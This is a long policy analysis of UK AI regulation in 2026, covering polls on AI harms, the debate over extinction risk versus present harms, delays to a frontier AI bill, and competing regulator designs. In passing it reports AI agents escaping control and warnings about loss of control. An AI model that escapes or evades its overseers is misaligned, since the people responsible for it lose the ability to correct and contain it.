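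Between the two surveys, the share of people concerned about the use of AI to assess eligibility for benefits rose from 44% to 59%. The share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%. The institutes warn that the samples differed, so these increases suggest a trend but do not prove it. Still, if two years of talk about extinction had crowded out worry about present harms, one would expect both shares to have fallen.

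Even so, only 18% of people in 2024 had heard of AI being used to assess benefit claims, compared with 93% for driverless cars. Attention to extinction risk is unlikely to be the cause, because awareness was similarly low in 2022. The better explanation is that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tells people little about its models, and that journalists have nothing to film when claims are scored out of sight.

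National averages also hide differences in concern between groups. In the 2024 survey, 91% of the public thought police face recognition was beneficial and 39% were concerned about it. Among the 198 Black respondents, 57% were concerned and 66% feared false accusations, though with so small a sample each figure could be off by about seven percentage points. A minister who relied on the national average would conclude that face recognition was popular and overlook the concerns of the people most likely to suffer from its mistakes.

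Newer polls show more unease about AI in general. King's College London found that the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) put the share at only 38% in June 2026, but 43% of its respondents said the risks and benefits were equal. The harms ONS respondents mentioned most were fake news, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* also described privacy and trust as the main worries.

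The public's biggest worry about AI may be its effect on work. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to destroy more jobs than it created. A ban on superintelligence or a law against biased software would do little about that, so neither camp is close to addressing what the public most wants ministers to deal with. There is much less disagreement about enforcement. TechRound reports Ada Lovelace Institute polling in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator with powers to enforce its rules.

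### Money, laws and ministers' time

None of this settles how talk of extinction affects the government. A member of the public can be very worried about extinction without worrying any less about bias, but ministers have a fixed number of officials, a budget that the Treasury has already divided up, and perhaps one chance in a parliament to pass an AI bill. They also respond more to intelligence briefings, companies and events than to the public's average level of concern. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

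*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review of the research, similarly concluded that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but do not settle how attention to extinction risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

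AISI receives nearly four times as much money as the EHRC, the equality regulator. This gap looks like the best evidence that attention to extinction risk draws attention away from present harms, but AISI did not cause the EHRC's decline in funding. The EHRC's budget has been stuck at about £17 million since around 2016, years before extinction from AI became a political subject, and inflation has since removed more than a quarter of its value. The comparison does show that ministers could find new money for AI when they wanted to, and chose not to spend it on discrimination.

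The ICO is a weaker example of extinction risk drawing resources away from present harms. It has more than £70 million a year, mostly from fees that organisations pay for handling personal data, so its income does not compete with AISI's. However, it has to cover every use of personal data as well as freedom of information, and AI is a small part of its work. AISI doesn't spend its whole budget on extinction risk either, since much of its work is on crime and national security.

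Parliament's record suggests that concern about extinction has not drawn legislators' attention away from present harms. Parliament has passed no law on extinction risk from AI and has barely debated the subject. Meanwhile, it has passed the Online Safety Act, created several offences for sexualised deepfakes and rewritten the rules on automated decisions. This attention to present harms has not always strengthened protections, since the new rules made it easier to automate decisions about people. Ministers defended that change as good for business and growth, an argument that did not depend on superintelligence. The pursuit of growth has probably been a bigger obstacle to stronger rights against algorithms than the fear of extinction has.

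In 2025 the government removed bias from AISI's remit, which is the clearest case of one concern displacing another inside government. But it is a poor example of extinction risk drawing attention away from present harms, because Peter Kyle justified the change by pointing to crime and national security, and mocked "doomsayers" in the same week.

Events in autumn 2026 are better evidence for the charge. Ministers let the human rights committee's November deadline pass without replying, while Burnham read MPs AISI's warning about losing control of AI the day after the institute sent it. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, notes how far the Prime Minister had moved, since he had earlier said he would need persuading to have a cabinet minister dedicated to AI. But the contrast may partly reflect the timing, because a large cyberattack on the DWP had just made the subject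 urgent, and a speech is easier to produce than a formal reply to 20 recommendations. Burnham's new attention has not led him to commit to legislation on frontier AI either.

Distraction may matter more when officials begin to draft a bill. Breese reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address. If there is only one AI bill in this parliament, drafting clauses about training runs will take time that could have gone to clauses about recruitment software. Distraction would then harm whichever camp had less influence over the draft.

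### Do developers gain from talk of extinction?

The suspicion about companies has persisted since 2023, when a City AM opinion piece warned that technology giants would dominate the summit and risk a "regulatory hijack". Critics now argue that large developers warn of a distant catastrophe because rules against it would not affect what they sell today, and because only rich companies could afford to comply. If this were right, we would expect the same companies to support rules on catastrophe and oppose rules on current products.

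AI developers have resisted rules on current products. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models should not count as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act. In 2025 it asked the British government for a broader copyright exception than ministers had proposed. Developers also pass liability on to deployers, as the human rights committee complained. A law that covered only extinction risk would not address any of these issues.

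The companies' record on catastrophic risk fits the theory much less well. If they were inviting scrutiny of future products to escape scrutiny of current ones, they would presumably have been keener on measures against catastrophe. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against mass casualties and similar disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and a year later it endorsed a milder bill that became law. In Britain, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first.

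Elon Musk's xAI has behaved much as the critics would predict. When the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, the company signed the chapter on safety and security but refused to sign those on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, and Meta signed none. AI companies' strategies differ, and LeCun's old accusation fits some of them much better than others.

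Most of this record fits a simpler account, in which developers often welcome regulation in general but resist particular rules that would bind them. On this account, general talk of extinction helps a company if it leads to summits and voluntary promises, and helps much less if it leads to a regulator who can stop a release. The critics are therefore right to distrust warnings that come without support for any enforceable rule.

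Whether frontier rules protect large companies from competition also depends on how Parliament writes them. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted nearly every start-up. Small companies would fare much worse under a certification scheme that applied to every model, or under an industry-funded standards body whose largest members wrote the tests.

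Regulating only present harms can suit developers too. If the law applies when somebody uses a system, the police force or employer using it is responsible, and the company that trained the model may have few duties. OpenAI asked for something close to this in Brussels. AISI is also open to capture, for a reason that has little to do with talk of extinction. It needs companies' permission to see their models, so it has a reason not to offend them.

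### The case for putting catastrophe first

Even if discussing extinction risk takes time from other work, it might be the right choice. In 2023, the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to them, and its title refers to the principle that the larger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously. That is a persuasive reason to investigate, but whether it also justifies giving catastrophe priority over other problems depends on what a government can do about it.

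A short calculation shows why. The expected number of deaths that British policy could prevent is the probability of the catastrophe, multiplied by the share of that probability the policy could remove and the number of people affected. The inputs here are illustrative. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years, a tenth of Evan Hubinger's figure, then the expected deaths are 690,000 among Britain's 69 million people and 82 million among the world's 8.2 billion. The table shows how many of these deaths Britain would prevent by removing different shares of the risk.

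| Share of the risk removed by British policy | Expected deaths prevented in Britain | Expected deaths prevented worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6,900 | 820,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69 | 8,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.7 | 82 |

For comparison, suppose that inaccurate and biased systems will certainly do serious harm to 200,000 people in Britain over the same ten years, and that a good law would prevent half of this harm. Most of these people would lose a job or a benefit payment, or spend a night in a cell. If 1,000 such harms are as bad as one death, the law would do as much good as preventing 100 deaths.

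If we count only British lives, preventing catastrophe is 69 times as valuable as the other law in the top row, somewhat less valuable in the middle row, and far less valuable in the bottom row. If we count everyone in the world, it is far more valuable in the first two rows but still slightly less valuable in the last.

The probability of catastrophe matters too, but Hubinger's estimate is much closer to the superforecasters' than the top row of the table is to the bottom, which differ by a factor of 10,000. The share of the risk that Britain could remove might also be zero, if an American or Chinese company would build the same system anyway, or negative, if strict British rules drove researchers to a country without them. Britain could remove a much larger share of present harms, because ministers run the DWP, fund the police and can change the law that binds every British employer.

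People who want to prioritise catastrophic risk therefore need to argue that Britain has influence. They can point to Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, AISI's expertise and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A treaty that Britain helped to secure could plausibly belong in the top row of the table, while a domestic ban that no other country copied would probably belong near the bottom. Two people who agree on the chance of extinction could still disagree about what Parliament should do this year if they disagree about Britain's influence.

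The calculation also makes the choice look starker than it is. A government has to decide where the next million pounds or the next week of drafting would do most good, not which problem should get its whole budget. An extra £1 million would increase AISI's budget by 1.5% and the EHRC's by nearly 6%, so it could easily do more good at the EHRC even if catastrophe were the more important problem overall.

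### Uncertainty and justice

Many people reject this way of choosing priorities, partly because nobody knows the numbers. Economists distinguish ordinary risk, where past cases give a usable probability, from deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how the outcome would come about. Extinction from AI belongs in the second group, so any calculation of its expected harm rests on guesses. The problem becomes worse if the calculation includes all the people who might live in future centuries, as some philosophers think it should. With trillions of lives at stake, even a one in a billion chance of helping could outweigh every wrongful arrest in Britain, and an equally small chance of doing harm could justify the opposite policy.

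This is a good argument against basing policy on the calculation alone, but it does not support treating the risk as zero, which would also be a very confident guess. A government that is unsure of the risk can still prefer measures that look sensible under many assumptions, such as requiring companies to report when they lose control of an agent. It can also fund work to reduce the uncertainty, which is much of what AISI does.

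The objection from justice would apply even if the numbers were certain. The calculation treats a wrongful arrest as a harm that a large enough benefit elsewhere could cancel out. Choudhury could reply that the police wronged him, and that lowering somebody else's risk of extinction does not put that right. His complaint is stronger because a public body was responsible and because its software made more mistakes about people of his ethnicity. Under equality law, a police force cannot defend unlawful discrimination by showing that it spent the money on something more useful.

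People worried about extinction can also appeal to justice. A company that takes even a small chance with everyone's lives imposes that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it and won't share the profits. The argument from justice is most useful for setting minimum duties. For example, the police have to find out whether their software is biased, however worrying the latest frontier model may be. The argument doesn't determine how large AISI's budget should be once public bodies have met those duties.

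### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether extinction risk and present harms are separate. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system destroys humanity in a single event, with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. These smaller harms include manipulation, surveillance and lost trust, which people usually call ethical or social risks.

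Present harms might accumulate into an existential catastrophe if fake videos make people doubt genuine news, automated attacks make hospitals and banks less reliable, and unfair decisions persuade some groups that the state is against them. A country could survive any one of these, but together they would leave it less able to cope with a shock such as a pandemic or a war, because people would no longer believe official advice and basic services would already be failing. The shock could then cause a collapse from which society does not recover, even though no AI system tried to harm anyone.

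*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can magnify other threats to humanity. For example, a model that spreads false claims about vaccines makes the next pandemic more dangerous without being an existential risk itself.

If this is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and Britain has more influence over that work than over a training run in Texas. That would move part of the catastrophe calculation towards the top row. It would also weaken the objection that existential risk distracts from present harms, because a minister who took existential risk seriously would have to care about disinformation and public trust.

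It is hard to show that the harms would accumulate, because societies also repair themselves. Courts overturn convictions, journalists expose bad systems, and people learn to doubt videos. Kasirzadeh's argument holds only if the damage builds up faster than the repairs and then passes a point from which recovery is impossible. Britain has recovered from wars and epidemics far more destructive than anything AI has done to it so far, but it has never had to recover while relying so heavily on connected computers.

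The argument is also much more plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, which can affect a whole country at once, than for a benefit advance that arrives a day late. Campaigners who rely on accumulation to win attention for every present harm could end up with a ranking they dislike, in which bias matters mainly to the extent that it threatens civilisation. The older argument, that the state should not treat people unfairly, applies to benefit claimants whether or not their cases add up to anything larger.

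## Why has the government not passed an AI law?

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 the party had changed Prime Minister and abolished the government's technology department, but had not published a draft of the law. Ministers have given several reasons, and now rely most on the argument that Britain cannot regulate foreign developers alone. That argument applied just as much when Labour made the promise.

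### From a promise to a delay

PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election. He had said that developers were following voluntary codes and that Labour would "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data". The government was vaguer in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but its list of bills did not include one on AI. In November, Kyle said he would legislate within the next year.

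Then Donald Trump returned to the White House, and at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 his vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The Guardian reported later that month that British ministers had delayed the bill to avoid a clash with Washington. In June, Kyle decided to wait for a larger bill covering both copyright and safety. *Fake bridge real consequences*, by the communications consultancy SEC Newgate, warned that this "comprehensive" bill might not appear until mid-2026. Keir Starmer left office in July 2026 without introducing it.

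Ministers under Starmer also began work on a law requiring testing before release, according to a Guardian report of 18 September 2026, but the plan was dropped. Such a law would have directly addressed the problem Anthropic exposed that month by launching Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI.

### The reasons for waiting

Starmer's main concern was growth. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), he predicted that Britain would be "one of the great AI superpowers" and pointed to more than £25 billion of investment since the election. He also named OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies Labour had promised to regulate, among those that had chosen London for an international office. Within months the government had signed co-operation agreements with both. A rule for a handful of developers would have cost most British start-ups nothing, so the main risk to growth was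 that those developers would invest elsewhere.

A dispute over copyright delayed the safety law. In December 2024 ministers proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and newspapers objected, and in 2025 peers voted repeatedly to make developers disclose what they had used. Kyle had put safety and copyright in the same bill, so disagreement over copyright held up the safety measure, which had support in several parties.

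Ministers also worried that rules would quickly become outdated. Kanishka Narayan said in his February evidence, published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that "static forms of regulation" might not suit a technology that changes so fast. He preferred schemes such as the AI Growth Lab, which is meant to let companies try products under supervision while regulators relax particular rules. The pace of change is a good argument against writing a fixed amount of computing power into a statute, but a poor one against requiring developers to let AISI test their models, because that duty would not depend on how the models worked.

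The same evidence suggests another reason: the minister did not then think long-term risk was the most pressing problem. He called the Bletchley summit "a very insular, elite conversation" and welcomed the shift he had just seen at a summit in India towards harms that people were already experiencing, such as violence against women and girls. He said AI was a significant advance, but not "some radically new magical thing". He gave present harms as a reason to talk less about distant ones, which is almost the reverse of what campaigners against discrimination complain about. By October he was speaking of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence".

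But Narayan has not adopted the campaigners' view of extinction. At the start of that month he wanted a middle course between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

### How much did Washington matter?

TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reports that campaigners argue American resistance to strong rules has quietly shaped British policy. Officials said instead that Britain already regulated AI and had to avoid hindering innovation. The evidence of American influence in 2025 is mostly circumstantial. The delay followed Trump's return, and ministers were seeking a technology deal with his administration. They signed it that September, but Washington suspended it in December over wider trade disagreements. Wendy Hall, the Southampton computer scientist,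 told a House of Commons committee that British universities and businesses were "very constrained" to work with the United States, which she called "totally against any regulation".

Britain's dependence on the United States was easier to see in 2026. At a Business and Trade Committee hearing in July, published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Liam Byrne said the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Two months later, the White House interrupted AISI's testing.

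Narayan replied with a plan to build "leverage". Britain would first secure enough foreign chips, then buy from more suppliers, and finally make its own products in a few areas, such as chips designed to run trained models. He had negotiated for 100,000 advanced processors. But he did not intend to spend large sums of public money on a British frontier language model, and he expected progress on British-made chips to take three to five years. If the plan works, a future government may have less reason to fear Washington, but it does little for a government that wants to legislate in 2027.

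### The end of the technology department

Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in his first week, three years after Rishi Sunak had created it. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes where its AI work went:

- AISI, and a task force to support the Prime Minister, moved to the centre of government.
- The business department took over AI adoption and preparedness, along with frontier and emerging technologies.
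- The culture department took over the government's AI incubator, the Government Digital Service and sole oversight of Ofcom.

Narayan began attending Cabinet, but not as a full cabinet minister. Ministers said technology was part of every industry and public service, so policy on it should not sit in a separate department. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, gave this view some support by listing the old department's problems, including low morale, perpetual restructuring and slow progress. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, expected tech policy to recede for a while and thought that might not be bad after six breathless years.

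The critics objected mainly to fragmentation. Ball thought it unclear how much of this work Narayan would oversee from day to day, and feared that AI policy was now spread too thinly for anyone to grasp. The changes also disrupted work immediately. One consultant who works closely with the government had given up on getting anything done before September or October. The human rights committee published its report on 14 September, in the middle of this upheaval, which may help to explain why ministers missed the deadline to reply.

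The move weakened some parts of AI policy more than others. AISI, which works on misuse and loss of control, gained a direct route to the Prime Minister, and its warning in November reached him quickly. The Government Digital Service, which helps departments use technology well, went to what Ball calls "traditionally a minnow of a department". The Service had been most effective in its early years, when it had the Cabinet Office's backing and could force reluctant departments to co-operate. Making the Department for Work and Pensions explain its fraud model would require similar authority.

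On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. This should help with fragmentation, at least on questions important enough for the Prime Minister to settle.

### What the government is doing instead

Narayan (2026) gave the fullest defence of the government's approach on 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He argued that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because nobody could enforce them, and that the breakthrough came in 1833 with the first four factory inspectors. He said Britain would "legislate wherever necessary", but also needed institutions with the expertise to act.

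The history is at least as good an argument for giving AISI legal powers. Parliament created those inspectors through the Factory Act, which gave them the right to enter mills and question the people inside. AISI has far more expertise than they did, but it has no right of entry.

In a written statement the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) promised stronger cyber defences for government and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. The autumn Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The announcement did not divide the sum between these purposes, so AISI's share is unclear.

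| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Risk it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Budget money | Announced | Cyberattacks and other misuse, with some work on loss of control |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Cyberattacks on essential services |
| Response team for AI agents | Announced | Loss of control on a small scale |
| Agreement through the G20 | Planned for 2027 | Loss of control and misuse |
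| Offences for sexualised deepfakes | In force | Present harms |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signed but not ratified | Present harms, including discrimination |

Most of the new activity is about security. Only the last measure, the convention, deals with biased decisions, and ministers have been slow to ratify it. In February Narayan said there were "no significant obstacles" to ratification, just a great deal of work.

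Even on cyberattacks, the bill leaves out government services. It covers essential services such as health, energy and water, and adds data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Ministers have promised only an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should apply to government services too. The Department for Work and Pensions, whose services an attack forced offline in November, may therefore stay outside the new rules for some time.

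### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's most ambitious plan is international. At Labour's conference in September he promised a "new global code" on AI, Breese reports. By the end of November this had become the Manchester Compact, which he wants the G20 countries to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
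- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and dangerous uses stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement because both the United States and China belong to it. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead efforts to prevent loss of control over AI but needs the support of both countries. However, the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations, so either country could block a declaration, or agree to it and do nothing. Governments can easily refuse, as Britain and the United States did when they rejected the Paris statement in 2025.

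A British law could also require the first three guardrails of any developer selling in Britain, and working through the G20 does not prevent ministers from passing one.

### Parties, unions and companies

The dispute does not follow party lines closely. The Conservatives' 2024 manifesto offered money for computing power and research into safe AI, but no new law. Viscount Camrose, who was Sunak's AI minister, has since argued that systems posing existential risks should be explicitly regulated, according to TechRepublic. Kyle moved in the opposite direction, promising a law before taking office and then delaying it. Frontier regulation seems to look easier to politicians who are not responsible for delivering it, though two cases are a small sample.

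The Liberal Democrats' 2024 manifesto promised a regulatory framework covering every sector, with transparency about public bodies' use of AI and safeguards against bias. These measures mostly address present harms. The Green Party wanted a precautionary approach, aligned with Europe, that would cover both future risks and discrimination.

In 2023 the SNP government in Edinburgh asked for an AI summit between the UK and devolved governments. Westminster controls data protection and most equality law, but Scottish ministers are responsible for hospitals and policing, so they could deal with some present harms themselves.

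Reform UK's position on AI regulation is the hardest to determine. Its 2025 promise to repeal the Online Safety Act suggests that it would resist new duties on technology companies, but it could oppose rules about online speech and still want dangerous models tested.

The trade unions have the most detailed proposal on AI at work. In April 2024 the TUC published a model bill that would have required employers to consult staff before using high-risk AI and allowed workers to ask for a human to review decisions about them. It would also have reversed the burden of proof in claims of discrimination by AI. The bill did not target companies that train frontier models. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, has generally favoured leaving AI to existing regulators. Many of its members use or adapt AI rather than train the largest models.

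OpenAI has called for binding rules on frontier developers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked American senators in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Given how the company opposed California's bill a year later, the test will be how it responds to actual clauses. Its position still matters to the argument in London, because a developer that asks for binding rules is less likely to abandon Britain over a moderate one. (It may, of course, want a single set of American or global rules and object to a separate British set.)

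### Are the developers beyond Britain's reach?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the government's case on 6 December, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he thought a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive, because Britain might lose access to them. Days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for such testing to become the norm. Byrne replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

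Byrne is right on the narrow legal point. Data protection law already binds foreign companies that serve British customers, and Ofcom can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act. In his October speech, Narayan said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world", meaning Elon Musk, and to have had the British position "upheld in practice". Musk's company did restrict Grok's editing of pictures of real people, though other governments were pressing it too. Ministers have also tabled a clause that, on Smith's reading, would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. They cannot easily argue that such companies are out of reach while asking Parliament for that power.

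Whether companies would stay in Britain depends on how much money they would lose by leaving. The image-hosting site Imgur blocked British users in 2025 after the Information Commissioner's Office warned that it planned to fine the site's owner. The message board 4chan refused to pay an Ofcom fine and sued the regulator in America. Both had little to lose in Britain, but a frontier developer with paying customers and a large London office has much more.

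The EU offers a better comparison, and its experience suggests that companies more often delay products than leave the market. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about four months after Britain and the United States, and Meta's social network Threads arrived five months late. But Meta has also withheld some of its open models from the EU altogether, and Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's. Avoiding regulation would not guarantee prompt access. Britain had no AI law when OpenAI released its video generator Sora there in February 2025, yet the release came at the same time as the EU's and more than two months after the United States'.

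Suppose a developer earns £1 billion a year from British customers and launches four models a year, each of which would raise those sales by £200 million a year. If compulsory testing delayed each British launch by 30 days, the company would lose about £66 million in sales a year, plus the cost of the tests. If it left Britain, it would lose the full £1 billion. These figures are invented, but the delay would have to be much longer, or British sales much less profitable, before leaving made commercial sense.

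The American government could change that calculation by forbidding companies to hand over models to a foreign regulator. They would probably obey, even if they lost their British sales. Reynolds's argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about Washington than as a claim about jurisdiction. Constantin reports that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government created a regulator. That access is worth protecting, because a government would want to know what models can do before criminals find out. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

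However, the US government interrupted AISI's access in September even though no British law had provoked it. Legislation might make another interruption more likely, but voluntary arrangements did not prevent that one. Ministers could reduce the risk by accepting an American agency's review when AISI could not get a model in time, though they would then be relying on American judgement. They could also legislate for a power to require testing and hold it in reserve, which would be less provocative than a duty covering every launch.

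None of this explains why ministers have not legislated on present harms. British police forces, departments and employers could not move abroad to avoid a duty to test their software for bias, and the White House has no obvious reason to care whether they do.

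## Could one law and one regulator cover both kinds of risk?

Alex Sobel, the MP behind the bill to ban superintelligence, also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants a law to protect people from discriminatory AI. He has called for a single regulator for the whole AI supply chain, with "the teeth to ensure enforcement". The business committee wants a regulator too, but mainly to check frontier models. If ministers decided to legislate, they would have to choose whether to give both jobs to one organisation and whether to cover both in one bill.

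### Four designs

| Design | What triggers the duties | Who bears them | Who enforces them | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI bill with a single regulator | A risky use or a risky model | Developers and deployers | A new AI regulator | Whatever the regulator neglects |
| A narrow frontier law | A model's size or dangerous abilities | A few large developers | A frontier regulator or ministers, with existing regulators handling everything else | Biased tools in fields with weak regulators or none |
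| Two linked regimes | A model's abilities in one, effects on people in the other | Large developers in one, deployers and their suppliers in the other | A frontier regulator and a rights regulator that must work together | Cases that each regulator thinks belong to the other |
| A light co-ordinating body | Any business's development, supply or use of AI | Businesses, with the details left to ministers | Mostly existing regulators | Dangerous models before release, and many decisions by public bodies |

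If only one kind of condition could bring an AI system under the law, the law would miss either the police's face-matching software or a dangerous model that its developer has not yet released.

The human rights committee's proposal is close to the single bill. Ministers have tabled a clause on inspecting AI companies that, as Smith describes it, could become a small version of the narrow law.

### The case for a narrow law

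Frontier developers, unlike their customers, can choose a model's training data and teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and they know most about its abilities. *From Turing to Tomorrow* therefore proposes an independent regulator for the companies that build the most advanced models. These companies would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give regulators, other businesses and users relevant information. The regulator would set principles and let companies work out how to meet them. AISI would probably stay separate from the regulator and advise it, so that companies would still talk freely to AISI.

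Britain often regulates both a technology and its uses, as the paper points out, although many people object that governments should regulate only the uses. For example, a drug company must prove that a medicine is safe enough, a doctor must prescribe it properly, and the patient may not sell it on. According to the paper, most of the economic gains from AI will probably come from using it, so prudent rules for a few developers need not slow growth much.

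The proposal would update existing equality law to deal with discrimination. Parliament could clarify who is liable when software discriminates through a complicated stand-in for ethnicity or disability, and could improve redress for people affected by automated hiring and firing. This seems more sensible than starting again, because courts and tribunals already know how to decide discrimination cases. It also makes the proposal broader than a law covering only frontier AI and fairly close to two linked regimes, although the paper says little about how the regulators would share cases.

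The paper's suggestions on scope need more work. It suggests that the law could cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model within a factor of ten of the largest. The second limit would rise as companies built larger models. If the largest model used 5 × 10^27 operations, one trained with 10^26 would fall outside that limit, even if better training methods had made it excellent at hacking. The paper accepts that regulators will probably have to consider abilities as well as size.

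*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute and academics, also supports a narrow bill, but only if ministers publish a timetable for dealing with other AI risks during the same parliament and give existing regulators much more money. (At the time, ministers had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade, 40 times what they had offered regulators to improve their skills.) The paper also advises against calling it an "AI bill", because that would suggest it did more than it did.

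The institute's reasons are mostly practical. Experts disagreed about how to test frontier models and which ones to cover, so Parliament should leave those details to specialists who can change them. Other harms mattered just as much, but ministers could deal with them by strengthening existing regulators. AISI would become independent by law but could not impose penalties. Its model would be the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcement, ministers might impose penalties temporarily, and a frontier regulator could be set up later.

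The conditions are essential because a narrow bill without them would leave most present harms unaddressed. After ministers described their planned bill as being about "tomorrow's models, not today's", a witness complained in evidence published by UK Parliament that it would do little about systems such as ChatGPT. Existing regulators also cannot handle "everything else" unless they have been given the job. Education regulators, for example, have no explicit remit over technology in schools, according to the transcript of the same session.

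The two papers agree on a lot, but they are not independent, since Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI co-wrote one and contributed to the other. Staff from Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft also contributed to the Tony Blair Institute paper, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it. The papers disagree mainly about when to create a regulator. The institute thought this could wait because frontier models posed only limited risks to security, which was reasonable in September 2024. After this year's cyberattacks and escaped agents, the same reasoning supports creating one soon.

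### Lord Holmes's co-ordinator

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, wants a broader and lighter approach. His bill, the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, would create an AI Authority to make sure that regulators take account of AI and do so consistently. The Authority would look for gaps between their responsibilities, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors. In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, Holmes (2026) argues that the present arrangements leave benefit claimants, job seekers and others with voluntary principles, uneven regulation and unclear routes to redress.

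The Authority would be cheap compared with a full regulator, and it would give somebody the job of finding gaps, which MPs have asked for since 2023. It would have much less power to fill them. The bill requires the Authority to "have regard to" a list of principles, including fairness and safety, but does not directly require anyone else to follow them. Ministers would write the rules for businesses later, along with any fines or offences. They could also abolish the Authority by regulations.

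The bill is demanding in one respect, because every business that uses AI would need a designated AI officer and would have to let accredited auditors examine its systems. As drafted, that includes a window cleaner who uses a chatbot to write invoices, unless ministers found a way to exempt him. A police force or a council would probably escape these duties because it is not a business, which is strange given that the bill is concerned with benefit claimants.

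According to Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?*, Holmes introduced the bill in November 2023 and brought it back with the same text after the general election. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* records no progress on the bill since its first reading in March 2025. The text therefore predates the incidents that have made frontier AI an urgent issue, and it contains no power to stop a release and no duty to report an escaped agent.

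### One European law, many regulators

The EU's AI Act is the best working example of a single law that covers both kinds of risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and regulates high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets essential public services (European Commission, *AI Act*). Most other uses face few rules or none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and developers of the most powerful ones must test for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law binds developers who sell in the EU, wherever they are based (amended text, Osborne Clarke, 2026).

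The chapter on general-purpose models was a late addition to a law about uses of AI. It has nevertheless taken effect sooner than most of the rules on those uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the main dates:

- February 2025: the first eight bans.
- August 2025: duties on developers of general-purpose models.
- August 2026: most other rules, and fines for those developers.
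- December 2026: a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- December 2027: rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and benefits.
- August 2028: rules for high-risk AI inside products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices.

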